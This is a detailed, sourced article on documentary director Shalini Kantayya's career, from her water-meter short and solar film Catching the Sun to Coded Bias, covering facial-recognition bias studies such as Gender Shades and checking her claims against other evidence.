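# The career of Shalini Kantayya, from environmental films to films about algorithms and data

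## Training, first films and early recognition

Shalini Kantayya is an American film director from Hartford, Connecticut, who works in Brooklyn. She has made four feature documentaries: *Catching the Sun* (2015), on solar power; *Coded Bias* (2020), on artificial intelligence; *TikTok, Boom.* (2022), on TikTok; and *Love Apptually* (2026), on dating apps. Her early work was about water and energy, and she was promoted for years as an eco-activist.

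Kantayya's later films are about algorithms. An algorithm is a fixed procedure, usually run by a computer, that turns data into a result such as a score, a ranking or a decision. A lender's software may turn an applicant's income and debts into a credit score. Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system is systematically less accurate for some groups of people, or treats them less favourably, as when software misidentifies women's faces more often than men's. Kantayya was already interested in technology at 30, when she described herself in a short Rediff profile, *First Look* (2007), as "a techhead, a tree-hugger and a humanist".

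### Education and *The Churning*

Kantayya earned a BA in media studies and international human rights at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, then an MFA in film direction at the City College of New York, according to *Shalini Kantayya*, a biography from her distributor, New Day Films. She also held a Fulbright, a US government grant for study, teaching or research abroad. Her biographies are vague about the grant; *Shalini Kantayya*, a profile from the American arts programme Animating Democracy, describes it as "in documentary" but gives no year or project. The same profile credits her with an earlier film, *The Churning*, which won best documentary at the Asian American Film Festival.

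*The Churning* may have come out of a job that Kantayya took in January 2001, when a colleague asked her to film the Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival on the Ganges. Tradition traces the festival to a myth in which gods and demons churn the ocean, which would explain the title. The biographies, however, do not connect the Fulbright, the festival and the film.

### *A Drop of Life*

The festival led to Kantayya's best-known early work. She told an interviewer in Outlook India's *Shalini Kantayya* that she spent 40 days living beside the river and became fond of it, but that the heaps of rubbish pilgrims threw in as offerings troubled her. She began to read about water supplies. The result was *A Drop of Life*, a 17-minute science-fiction short that she made while still a student, "raising money in bits and pieces", according to the website Lassi with Lavina.

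A library record from pS-Eau, a French water and sanitation network, dates Kantayya's short film to January 2006 (*a Drop of Life*, 2006). The New Day Films catalogue gives its release year as 2017 (*A Drop of Life*, 2017). Kantayya was already discussing the film in 2007, so 2017 cannot be the year she made it, but it may be the year the distributor took it on.

The story takes place in the near future in Kutch, a district of Gujarat in western India. Mirabai, a schoolteacher who has given up city life, sees more and more of the village children fall ill after a company installs a water meter that makes villagers swipe a prepaid card to run the pump. Nia, an African American executive at a water corporation called Hydron, arrives from New York to demonstrate the meter, but later needs a drink and has no card.

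The plot is based on an argument about how such a meter can make people sick. The village once drew free water from wells. Under the new system, each household gets a fixed free ration and pays for anything beyond it, so a family that runs out of both water and money turns to a dirty source. Kantayya described the real-world version in Carnegie Council's *Shalini Kantayya* (2017), an interview for an American ethics institute. She said a World Bank policy had allotted each family a set number of litres regardless of its size. Large households therefore use up their free water soonest.

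Queen's University's *The WASH Campaign in South Africa* (2009), a nine-minute programme on free basic water and prepaid meters, shows residents of poor communities complaining about how little water each household receives and researchers discussing how the meters affect handwashing. This makes the mechanism in Kantayya's film plausible but falls well short of proving that meters cause epidemics.

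Prepaid meters also have defenders. *Access Anytime* (William and Tamba, 2025) credits card-operated distribution points with supplying water around the clock in rural Tanzanian villages that had long put up with unreliable water and clumsy payment systems. William and Tamba are promoting their own project, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting. Still, Kantayya's fictional company charges for water that people already had, while William and Tamba say their project brought a better supply. A meter could do harm in one village and good in the other, and Kantayya's choice of setting limits the film to the harmful case.

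Kantayya has explained the film's origin in several ways. In the 2007 interview, she started with the Ganges. Ten years later, she told Carnegie Council that she had probably watched *Blade Runner* too many times and had imagined "sci-fi meters" that would release water only after payment. She then went to the People's World Water Forum, a gathering of campaigners, and learned that such meters existed. In the same conversation, she said she had based the film on real events in Orange Farm, a township near Johannesburg, and moved them to India.

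These accounts are compatible if she took the subject from the river and the device from science fiction, then added the South African events to the script after the forum. However, she has not described that sequence herself, and "based on a real story" is an odd description of something that began as an invention.

The South African story also has a factual problem. Kantayya said that 5,000 people died of cholera after residents turned to a second water source. South Africa's large outbreak of 2000–01 centred on KwaZulu-Natal, hundreds of kilometres from Orange Farm, and officials recorded more than 100,000 cases but only a few hundred deaths. She may have conflated two outbreaks. The film does not depend on the number, but campaigners who repeat it would overstate the toll many times over.

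Her forecast of global water scarcity has also changed. In 2007 Kantayya told Outlook India that two-thirds of the world's population would lack adequate access to water by 2027. By 2017 she was citing one-third to one-half, "an estimated 4 billion people", for the same year, and crediting the statistic to *Blue Gold*, a book by the Canadian campaigner Maude Barlow. In a world of about 8 billion people, that lowers the forecast from 5.3 billion to between 2.7 and 4 billion.

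How accurate either version is depends on how access is defined. The World Health Organization and UNICEF, which monitor drinking water for the United Nations, estimated that 2.1 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water in 2024, meaning water that is at home, available when needed and free of contamination. By that measure, the 2007 forecast was far too high, and even the low end of the 2017 range was too high. UN reports also estimate that roughly half the world's people face severe water scarcity for at least part of the year, which is close to Kantayya's 4 billion. But people in water-scarce regions can still have clean tap water, and in 2017 she was speaking specifically about clean drinking water.

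Kantayya's short film *a DROP of LIFE* won Best Short at the Palm Beach International Film Festival and an audience award at another competition. It was also nominated at a short-film festival in Tokyo and broadcast on national television in India and the United States. According to the film's page at Chicken & Egg Pictures, a fund for women filmmakers, organisers used it to campaign for water rights in 40 villages across Africa. Kantayya has said that campaigners played the film on a laptop and translated it aloud into local languages as it ran.

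The figure of 40 villages comes from Kantayya and from organisations that supported or distributed her work. It counts showings and does not show whether any village changed its water policy afterwards. Kantayya has also said that a few of the more than one hundred campuses she visited have banned bottled water. This is a more definite outcome, but she did not name the campuses or show that her visits caused the bans.

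With hindsight, the prepaid water meter looks like an early example of her later subject, algorithms. It releases or withholds water depending on the credit on a card, which makes it a very simple algorithm by the definition above. Kantayya's own complaint was about ownership. She told Lassi with Lavina that corporate control of water was "the human rights issue of the millennium", and did not describe the meter as an algorithm.

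### *On the Lot*

In 2007 Kantayya competed in *On the Lot*, a reality television contest for directors that Steven Spielberg and Mark Burnett produced. Fox broadcast its only season from May to August. The prize was a $1 million development deal with DreamWorks, the studio Spielberg co-founded.

The contest drew about 12,000 submissions, from which 50 semi-finalists were chosen. Judges cut these to 18 over three rounds. Contestants first had about twelve hours to build a story from a one-line premise and pitch it. They then worked in threes to write, shoot and edit a short within 24 hours, with each member directing one scene. Kantayya's team made *Smile*, and the judges eliminated both of her partners. Finally, contestants had an hour with a professional crew to film a single page of script. After that, viewers voted, and the directors with the fewest votes left.

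Kantayya showed four films as a finalist on *On the Lot*. *Love in the Year 2007* was a one-minute comedy about a woman disappointed by the men she meets through speed dating and other methods. *Laughing Out Loud: A Comic Journey*, a three-minute film about a gay comedian, was her only documentary of the contest. Michael Bay, that week's guest judge, liked it best of the five films shown. Mark Bell, who reviewed the series for Film Threat, took it for a mockumentary. Bell (2007), in *Sneaking "On the Lot"*, complained of stock images such as steaming manhole covers. But he thought *Dr. In-Law*, a comedy about a man's revenge on his father-in-law, was "pretty funny".

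In her last entry, *First Sight*, a shallow young woman gets a pair of sunglasses that reveal people's inner beauty. The regular judges, Carrie Fisher and Garry Marshall, disagreed about it. Bell thought the film took too long to reach its point and then pushed the moral too hard. He predicted that Kantayya and another director, Hilary Graham, would be eliminated the following week.

During the contest, Kantayya spoke of making a film every five days while barely sleeping or eating. Five days was the stated production time for each short, but the finalists took turns on air, so her four films appeared over about six weeks. Sceptics believed that a batch of films from the early rounds, including *Laughing Out Loud*, were the contestants' old audition films presented as new.

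Bell's prediction was right. Kantayya and Graham left in a double elimination that reduced the field from ten directors to eight. Two more directors left a week later, leaving six, and Reality TV World counted them as the eleventh and twelfth to go. Kantayya therefore finished ninth or tenth of the 18 finalists. Her biographies say that she reached "the top 10 out of 12,000 filmmakers", which is fair, although 12,000 was the contest's count of submissions rather than filmmakers.

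Kantayya was one of two women among the final ten. Lassi with Lavina calls her the only woman in the top ten, but Graham was there too. Ullian (2007), in *COM alum featured in new FOX television show*, had already profiled Graham for Boston University as one of the last 15, while the finalists were living together in a house in Los Angeles.

Kantayya made her clearest early statements about film and activism during the publicity for the show. She told Outlook India that her love of filmmaking was "deeply tied" to her love of human rights, and that people change more because they feel something "viscerally and emotionally" than because they know something. *A Drop of Life* already follows that principle, since the executive understands what the meter does only when she is thirsty herself.

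Kantayya also resisted the label of activist filmmaker. She said her art and her activism were at odds at times, and she hoped nobody would mind if she made a horror film or a big-budget action picture. She most wished she had made the first three *Star Wars* films. She had made mostly comedy and fantasy in a contest, but she later built her reputation on documentaries.

### A company and two programmes

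Kantayya makes her films through her own production company, 7th Empire Media. Some accounts date its founding to 2011, but the company was active at least four years earlier. The Big Vision Podcast (2007) introduced her that October as its head, with a mission "to bring a professional voice to the unheard through media". The 2011 date might refer to a formal registration. The company's stated mission has since changed to include the environment, and New Day Films now gives it as creating "a culture of human rights and a sustainable planet" through visual storytelling.

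She also became a TED Fellow, through a programme run by the conference organisation TED to support people early in their careers. TED looks for candidates with a strong record who have not yet held many other fellowships, and says that fellows gain confidence and a clearer sense of direction. Her biographies don't give the year, but it was 2009 or later, because the programme marked its tenth anniversary in 2019 (Shahani, 2019, *My last year as a TED Senior Fellow*). It was probably before 2015, since her Chicken & Egg Pictures biography lists the fellowship but not her first feature.

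In 2012 Kantayya was a finalist for a programme run by the broadcaster ABC and the Directors Guild of America (DGA), the directors' union, and meant to increase diversity among television directors. Participants observe established directors at work on ABC series and receive mentoring from them. Executives, series producers and guild members scored the entries on criteria including storytelling, performances and technical execution. Blavity's list of 31 finalists for 2012–14 also included the actor Regina King and Ryan Coogler, who later directed *Black Panther*. Only 14 directors attended the orientation that August, according to the DGA (2012). Kantayya was probably not one of them, since her later biographies still call her a finalist.

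## Catching the Sun (2015) and the case for rooftop solar

When Kantayya became a finalist for the ABC programme in 2012, she had been working for about three years on her first feature documentary, *Catching the Sun*, about solar power and the people who hope to make a living from it. She told Carnegie Council that her water film had partly led her to the subject, because anyone who cares about water has to rethink how people make and use energy. By her own account, she "didn't know anything about solar" when she started.

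Van Jones, a campaigner for environmental jobs and a friend of Kantayya's, introduced her to Solar Richmond, a non-profit in Richmond, California, that trains low-income residents to install solar panels. Most of the trainees she met were young men from working-class backgrounds, according to *Catching The Sun* (2016), an article on the environmental news site DeSmog. Their excitement made her wonder whether solar could provide jobs as well as cleaner energy.

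In *Meet New Day*, a statement for her distributor, Kantayya says filming took five years, while DeSmog calls the film a six-year project. The two figures can both be right. The film follows Jones as he leaves for a White House job in 2009, and five years of shooting from then would end in 2014, a year before the premiere.

Funding for the film came in stages. Kantayya received $125,000 in 2012, when the film was called *Solarize This*, according to the MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *7th Empire Media*. The Ford Foundation approved another $200,000 in April 2013, when the title was *Chasing the Sun*. Sundance Institute's *Catching The Sun* lists a documentary grant in 2014, and Firelight Media accepted Kantayya into its Documentary Lab for 2014–15. Emerson College's library record, *Catching the sun*, also lists two smaller funders, the Chorus Foundation and the Fledgling Fund, and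 credits Ford's contribution to its documentary programme, JustFilms.

MacArthur and Ford had both backed a film about three trainees in Richmond, and the 2012 plan already included a comparison to China. The finished film features only two trainees, alongside a Chinese businessman, a conservative activist from Georgia and Jones.

### The refinery and the trainees

*Catching the Sun* opens with a fire at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond on 6 August 2012. A pipe burst and released a cloud of flammable vapour. Nineteen workers escaped the cloud before it ignited and sent smoke across the area. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron had repeatedly failed over ten years to upgrade badly corroded piping.

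Several reviews say that the fire put 15,000 people in hospital. The board's figure is for people who sought medical treatment in the following weeks, and hospitals admitted only about 20 of them.

Kantayya uses the fire to introduce her argument about who is harmed by oil. She described Richmond as a city with high rates of asthma, cancer and unemployment, and Chevron was its biggest employer. DeSmog reports that the company spent at least $1.2 million on three city council races in 2012, and two candidates friendly to it won. In 2014 it spent $3 million and all four of its candidates lost. The 2012 results support Kantayya's view that oil wealth buys political power, though voters can resist it, as they did in 2014.

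However, the opening is a poor fit for a film about solar panels, because refineries mainly make fuel for vehicles and California generates almost none of its electricity from oil. Solar panels on every roof in Richmond would have barely reduced demand for the refinery's products unless residents also bought electric cars.

Kantayya makes the film's argument about jobs through the trainees. One of them, Eddie Wiltz, is a young man who could not find even entry-level work. Kantayya remembered his face when he first got a radio to play on solar power, and his pride in telling a neighbour how much money the panels would save. Wiltz did not want a job at Chevron. His father had developed asthma, which Kantayya blamed on the industry, and had died of lung cancer.

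Paul Mudrow, an unemployed man in his forties, has a harder time. The Village Voice's *Solar-Energy Doc ‘Catching the Sun’ Makes a Case That Can’t Be Denied* describes a trainee of that age who completes the course and then struggles to find a job. His story complicates the film's optimism, since a programme can train installers without creating jobs for them.

### Jiang, Dooley and Jones

The film uses Zhongwei "Wally" Jiang, the founder of a solar company called WesTech, to show what the United States could lose to China. His village had no electricity until he was seven. By the time of the film, his business employed 15,000 people and was growing by half each year, and he dreamed of building a "solar city" in Texas. Kantayya liked that he wanted both to do good and "to make a lot of money". The Chinese government backed him financially, and she presented his success as a result of long-term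 policy.

Debbie Dooley is an activist in the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and big government. She helped form the Green Tea Coalition, an alliance of right-wing and environmental groups that pressed Georgia's main electric utility to use more solar. Dooley argues that solar panels give households freedom, because most otherwise have to buy electricity from a single utility at whatever price it charges.

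Jones focuses on poverty. He co-founded Green for All, a group that promotes environmental jobs for poor communities, and joined the Obama administration as an adviser on such jobs. He resigned within months after conservative media attacked him as a radical. People's World's *“Catching the Sun,” saving the Earth* (2016) quotes him comparing the experience to "being mugged in a parking lot". His part of the film explains why Kantayya expected little from the federal government.

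All three want more solar power, but they would not necessarily support the same laws. Jiang relied on state backing, which is hard to reconcile with Dooley's support for a free market. Even the rules Kantayya favoured for rooftop panels require utilities to buy electricity on terms set by the state. The film makes a good case that solar appeals across party lines, but people who agree on the technology may still disagree about who should pay for it.

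### Who owns the power

Kantayya told Carnegie Council that she had come to the work "not as an environmentalist but as someone who really cared about the underdog". She wanted environmentalism to be a working-class movement. She tested her arguments on her mother, who was bored by explanations of climate change but interested in saving $70 a month on electricity.

Kantayya argues that fossil-fuel power concentrated wealth and political influence in a few hands. It needs mines or wells, steam turbines and long transmission lines, which few companies can afford, and governments created monopolies to build and run them. A household can put a solar panel on its own roof and use the electricity on the spot, so solar could spread ownership and its income much more widely. How fast this happens depends on the states, which regulate the utilities.

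Small panels do not necessarily lead to widespread ownership. Kantayya praised companies that install panels for essentially no money down, but under many such deals the company owns the panels and the household pays to use them. Most American solar capacity is in large solar farms rather than on houses. These farms can be as centrally owned as a coal plant, and Jiang's solar city would have been another such project.

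Kantayya also said that the most efficient place to make energy is where people use it. But American power lines lose only about 5% of the electricity they carry, and a large solar farm produces electricity at less than half the cost per unit of a rooftop system. If cheap, clean power were the only goal, solar farms would usually be the better choice. The case for rooftops therefore depends on who gets the money, which was Kantayya's main concern.

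She wanted states to adopt two policies. One was net metering, which she called "a wonky word for a very sexy policy". The other was a renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. California's target was 33% by 2020.

### How net metering works

Net metering credits owners of solar panels for the electricity they send to the grid. Under full net metering, the credit equals the retail price. Panels produce the most electricity around midday, when many people are out, so a typical solar home exports electricity then and buys some back in the evening.

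Suppose a home uses 700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a month, its panels generate 600, and electricity costs 30 cents per kWh. Without panels, the household would pay $210. The home uses 300 kWh of its solar power directly and exports the other 300, so it imports 400 from the grid. Under full net metering, the exports cancel out 300 of the imported kWh, and the household pays $30 for the remaining 100. If exports earn only 8 cents per kWh, the household pays $120 for its imports minus a $24 credit, for a total of $96.

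Kantayya described the policy as the utility paying the customer. This household still pays the utility, though far less than before. A home that generates more than it uses over a year may receive money, but usually at a much lower rate per kWh.

The main objection concerns the $66 difference between the two solar bills. Much of the retail price covers poles, wires and maintenance, which the solar home still relies on every evening. If its exports save the utility only 8 cents per kWh, a credit of 30 cents leaves the utility $66 short, and it will raise prices for everyone to make up the money. Kantayya had called net metering a "redistribution of wealth", but by this argument it shifts costs from solar owners, who have higher incomes than average, to renters and people who cannot afford panels.

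Utilities feared what they called a "death spiral", in which higher prices would drive more customers to solar and force prices up again. Kantayya quoted the phrase as a sign that distant power stations no longer made sense, but did not mention how the spiral would affect customers without solar.

Supporters of net metering reply that 8 cents is too low. Rooftop panels can save a utility the cost of new power stations and transmission lines, and they reduce pollution. Any shift in costs is tiny where few homes have panels. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in January 2017 that rooftop and other small-scale solar raised the average American electricity price by at most 0.03 cents per kWh. That would add at most 21 cents to the monthly bill of a home that buys 700 kWh.

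That reply was convincing for most of the country when Kantayya was promoting the film, but it is harder to accept in California today. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, estimated that rooftop solar shifted $8.5 billion in costs onto other customers in 2024. An analyst working for the solar industry calculated a net benefit of $1.5 billion, partly because he did not count electricity that homes generate and use themselves as a loss to other customers. Even if he is right about that, California now has so much solar power at midday that an extra kilowatt-hour sent to the grid then is often worth very little.

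Whether or not net metering is fair, it strongly affects how many people buy solar panels. Nevada ended full net metering at the end of 2015, and several large installers stopped selling there. The state restored most of the credit in 2017. Nevada's experience supports Kantayya's claim that state policy determines how quickly rooftop solar spreads.

### Jobs, costs and China

Kantayya's job figures were cautious. In the Carnegie Council interview, dated 2 February 2017, she said that the American solar industry had 200,000 workers. Five days later, Korosec (2017) reported in Fortune a new count of 260,077, up nearly 25% in a year. Kantayya was evidently using the previous count. She also said that the industry had almost doubled while she made the film, but it had more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, according to The Solar Foundation's *National Solar Jobs Census 2016*, an annual survey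 of employers. The survey counts people who spend at least half their working time on solar, and about 90% of them spend all of it.

She was also right that solar employed more people than coal. The Department of Energy counted about 160,000 jobs in coal mining and coal power combined for 2016. But coal produced about 30% of the country's electricity, and solar little more than 1%. Most solar workers were building new capacity, work that ends once the panels are installed.

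Later figures suggest that solar growth does not guarantee job growth. The industry employed about 280,000 people in 2024, 8% more than in 2016, but installed roughly three times as much capacity. Installation had become more efficient, and a growing share of panels went to large solar farms, which need fewer workers per panel.

Her claims about cost were looser. She said that solar had reached grid parity, meaning it cost no more than other electricity, in 80 countries. The World Economic Forum had put the number at just over 30 in December 2016. Kantayya may have been thinking of a Deutsche Bank forecast that solar would reach parity in 80% of the world market by 2017. She also said that solar's "almost zero marginal cost" meant it needs almost no upkeep. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of electricity, which is close to zero for solar because sunlight is free. Upkeep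 is a separate expense, and owners usually have to replace the inverter, which makes a panel's output usable in the home, at least once.

American policy has since moved away from what the film recommends. In April 2023 California replaced net metering for new solar customers with a system that pays them about 8 cents per kWh on average for electricity they send to the grid, the lower rate used in the example. Many buyers now add a battery to use their midday electricity in the evening instead of selling it cheaply. In July 2025 Congress voted to end the 30% federal tax credit for homeowners who buy panels at the end of that year. It also required solar farms to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for credits.

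China is further ahead than when Kantayya filmed Jiang. Its factories have more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of panel production, and in 2025 it passed 1,000 gigawatts of installed solar, several times the American total. Kantayya's warning about losing the industry was sound, but leading it has not protected China's solar workers. Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that prices collapsed, and five of the largest companies cut almost a third of their workers in 2024.

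### Release and the Suncatcher campaign

*Catching the Sun* premiered at the Los Angeles Film Festival in June 2015. It opened in New York on 1 April 2016 and reached Netflix on 22 April, Earth Day, with Leonardo DiCaprio as an executive producer. The New York Times made it a Critics' Pick, and it received a nomination for a 2016 Environmental Media Award, according to 7th Empire Media's *Catching the Sun*. American embassies showed it abroad, and Kantayya said a hundred mayors from around the world saw it at the invitation of John Kerry, then secretary of state.

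The Village Voice liked the film and found it most persuasive on the need for solar across party lines. Daniel Eagan of Film Journal International called it "superficial" and compared it to a corporate brochure, in a review excerpted on the film's Rotten Tomatoes page. The comparison is partly fair, since Kantayya leaves the case against net metering largely to its opponents, but she also includes a trainee who cannot find work, whom a brochure would probably have left out. Michael Rechtshaffen of the Los Angeles Times welcomed the film's optimism but wanted a tighter focus, a predictable problem for a film that expanded from three trainees to two countries and national politics.

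Kantayya always meant to accompany the film with a wider campaign. More than 200 organisations backed the campaign, called Suncatcher, which combined screenings with short films about solar policy. The Conservation Media Group, which funds environmental films, gave it $10,000. One short explained net metering, and Vote Solar, a group that lobbies for solar power, used it to launch a pledge for supporters to sign. Eight more videos featured Jiang, Jones, Wiltz and others, although one seems to be the trailer for Catching the Sun.

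The campaign planned to judge its long-term success by changes in local and state policy. The Conservation Media Group reports press coverage and the use of the shorts by groups in California and North Carolina, but does not report any resulting law or regulation.

### "Power to the People"

Kantayya next worked in television, directing "Power to the People", the last episode in the second season of National Geographic's *Breakthrough*, a series about scientists and new technology. The episode, narrated by Chris Pine, aired on 6 June 2017. It is about microgrids, small power systems that can run independently of the main grid. The microgrids in the episode collect solar energy and store it in batteries.

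Much of the episode follows engineers carrying equipment across the Himalayas to the monastery village of Lingshed in Ladakh, in northern India. They installed 14 microgrids there, according to IEEE Smart Village (2017), the engineering charity that funded the project. The charity also supported a wider programme of 65 solar grids in Ladakh, serving more than 2,200 people. Other scenes cover ageing electricity networks in the United States and feature the head of GE Power, a large maker of power-station equipment.

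A microgrid is close to Kantayya's ideal of energy that people make and use in the same place. A village without a utility also has no disputes about export prices. But someone still has to pay for the microgrid, and in Lingshed a charity did.

The episode brought Kantayya into a series about technology, and its heroes are engineers, whereas those of *Catching the Sun* were job-seekers and campaigners. But it was still about solar power, so it is weak evidence that she was turning towards algorithms. The same season included an episode on artificial intelligence and big data, but Shane Carruth and Kurt Sayenga directed it. BroadwayWorld's *National Geographic Presents Second Season of Critically Acclaimed Series BREAKTHROUGH* (2017) says the episode covers software that predicts where crimes will happen and includes a warning that such technology could be turned against the public.

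## Coded Bias (2020) and the turn to artificial intelligence

Kantayya began her second feature documentary, *Coded Bias*, around 2018, a year after the microgrid episode aired. She admits she did not know what an algorithm was. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*, she said that everything she knew about artificial intelligence came from the imagination of Steven Spielberg or Stanley Kubrick.

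Two works turned Kantayya's attention to artificial intelligence. One was *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund. O'Neil uses the title phrase for scoring systems that are secret, widely used and harmful to the people they score. The other was a TED talk by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about software that worked badly on dark-skinned faces like her own. Kantayya was alarmed that employers, hospitals and police forces relied on systems that nobody outside the companies selling them had checked.

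By Kantayya's account, the change of subject was smaller than it looks. In a 2020 interview with Shah for The American Prospect, she said that all her work is about how "disruptive technologies" affect equality. Her examples were the water meter in *A Drop of Life* and home solar panels, which she hoped would spread power more widely. The description fits, but she gave it in hindsight, and the concern for "the underdog" that she had mentioned in 2017 links the films just as well.

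### Making the film

Kantayya's working title for *Coded Bias* was *Racist Robots*. She loved it, she said in Filmmaker Magazine's *Male Science Fiction Movies are About Men Having a Romance…*, "but people wouldn't let me keep it". For two years she avoided discussing the project at parties. She had no training in data science and was afraid of explaining algorithms wrongly, according to Independent Lens' *“Coded Bias” Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021). So she asked a lot of questions, and the finished film features seven people with doctorates.

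Kantayya started with about four interviews and no fixed story. She explained that Buolamwini became the lead because Buolamwini was doing the research and also talking to communities that the technology could harm (Martin, 2020, *Shalini Kantayya shows how sci-fi is becoming reality in her AI doc*). Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, provides much of the film's history of AI (Harvard Magazine, 2021, *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*). The film had no ending until Buolamwini testified before Congress in May 2019. While researching the film, Kantayya also came across the work of Judith Duportail, a French journalist who had investigated Tinder.

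Kantayya found experts more easily than victims. Few people knew that an algorithm had treated them unfairly, she said in *HotDocs Interview* (Mjølkeråen, 2020), so she relied on the researchers to lead her to victims. She used facial recognition, which is easy to picture, to introduce less visible systems. She also left out enough material on health care, hiring and prison sentencing to make a series. As a result, the film's best evidence is about cameras, and it has much less on the scoring systems that had drawn her to the subject.

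An artificial voice narrates parts of the film. At first it reads real messages from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and sexist abuse within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. Halfway through, a smoother voice takes over with lines the filmmakers wrote. Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that she wanted viewers to ask whether "that same technology" should decide who gets health care. But hospitals use a different technology, scoring software that ranks patients using their records. Users had also deliberately provoked Tay, so the narration, though memorable, is poor evidence about hospitals.

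### The white mask and *Gender Shades*

The film opens with Buolamwini's art project, a mirror that would lay other faces over her reflection. The software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. Kantayya saw the problem during filming. In a 2020 interview for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, titled *Coded Bias*, she described standing beside Buolamwini while the software detected only Kantayya's face.

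The mask shows a failure of face detection, the task of finding a face in an image. This led Buolamwini to test a different task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The researchers ran the portraits through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

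Share of faces given the wrong gender:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's system misclassified about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women, but only one of about 385 lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate of 12.1% did not show this difference.

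The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap by looking separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members' skin colours varied. There, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. Skin colour may not be the whole cause. The researchers suggested that the systems might also have learned from too few examples of certain facial shapes, or of the ways women in different cultures present themselves.

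### London, Brooklyn, Houston and China

Kantayya filmed in London because British police let human rights observers watch their trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the scene that she says moves her every time, officers search a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform after the system wrongly matches him to a suspect. The system was performing badly at the time. University of Essex researchers who attended six of the Metropolitan Police's trials could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct.

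The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn wanted to replace tenants' key fobs with facial recognition. The tenants, most of them black, objected. They worried about errors, but also about being tracked, and a more accurate system would have recorded their movements more reliably. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher in Houston, received a poor rating from software that compared his pupils' test results with predictions based on their earlier scores. SAS, which made the software, did not disclose the full calculation, so teachers could not check their ratings. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, and the school district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Kantayya overstated this result when she told Pondering AI, whose host is an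 adviser at SAS, that a court had overturned the decision against Santos.

The woman in China is content with surveillance and likes the idea of scores that tell her whom to trust. Kantayya compares the scene to an episode of the science-fiction series *Black Mirror*. She included it partly because teenagers she met in the United States sounded more like this woman than like Kantayya. The scene shows that people can welcome surveillance, but it is a poor guide to Chinese policy. Kantayya told Stanford HAI that the government gives people a score and that friends' scores can affect it. China has never had a single national score for every citizen. Some cities have tried points schemes, but the national system consists mainly of company records and blacklists, such as one for people who defy court judgments.

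The film also covers a 2010 experiment in which Facebook reminded users to vote and showed them which of their friends had voted, producing an estimated 340,000 extra votes. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci concludes in the film that Facebook could swing an election. The experiment raised turnout without favouring a candidate, so it supports her conclusion only if one assumes that Facebook would show such reminders selectively.

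### Two arguments against facial recognition

*Coded Bias* makes one argument about accuracy and another about liberty. The mask, *Gender Shades* and the London schoolboy support the claim that these systems fail some groups more than others. The Brooklyn tenants and the woman in China raise a different worry, which Devika Girish put well in her New York Times review: "even if it were perfect, it would infringe dangerously on people's liberties". In London, police also stop a man for covering his face as he passes the cameras, a case that involves no software error.

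The two arguments can conflict. A company can answer the first by making its software better at recognising black faces, which also makes it better at tracking black people. Buolamwini was aware of this. At the premiere she said that people must always ask "Should this exist", according to Kendall in *Now Streaming*.

Amazon gave the fullest reply to the accuracy research. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini had repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and found that Amazon's Rekognition software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, objected in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that they had tested an outdated version. AWS had found no significant difference between ethnic groups in its own test on more than 12,000 images. It also said that guessing gender and matching faces are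 separate technologies, and that police should accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. The technology think tank ITIF made the same distinction between technologies in its *Note to Press* (2019), which criticised journalists for confusing facial analysis with facial recognition.

Amazon was right about the distinction, and Buolamwini and Gebru had called for separate tests of identification. But when the US government's standards institute, NIST, ran such tests on 189 algorithms in 2019, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for black and Asian faces as for white ones. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. The 99% rule was only advice, and a sheriff's office in Oregon, then Rekognition's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

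Public testing did lead to improvements. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of *Gender Shades*, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5%. But *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, found a gap of 19.1 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups at Clarifai, which had not been included in the earlier tests, compared with half a point or less at Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers suggested that companies may fix only what outsiders publicly measure. Still, because accuracy improved so quickly, the argument about liberty is likely to outlast the one about accuracy.

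### Who gets to decide

Kantayya's main remedy is law. She agrees with O'Neil that the United States needs a regulator for algorithms like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. She often adds that believing in an FDA "doesn't mean I don't like food". She called technology in America a "wild, wild West" compared with Europe, where data protection is a right.

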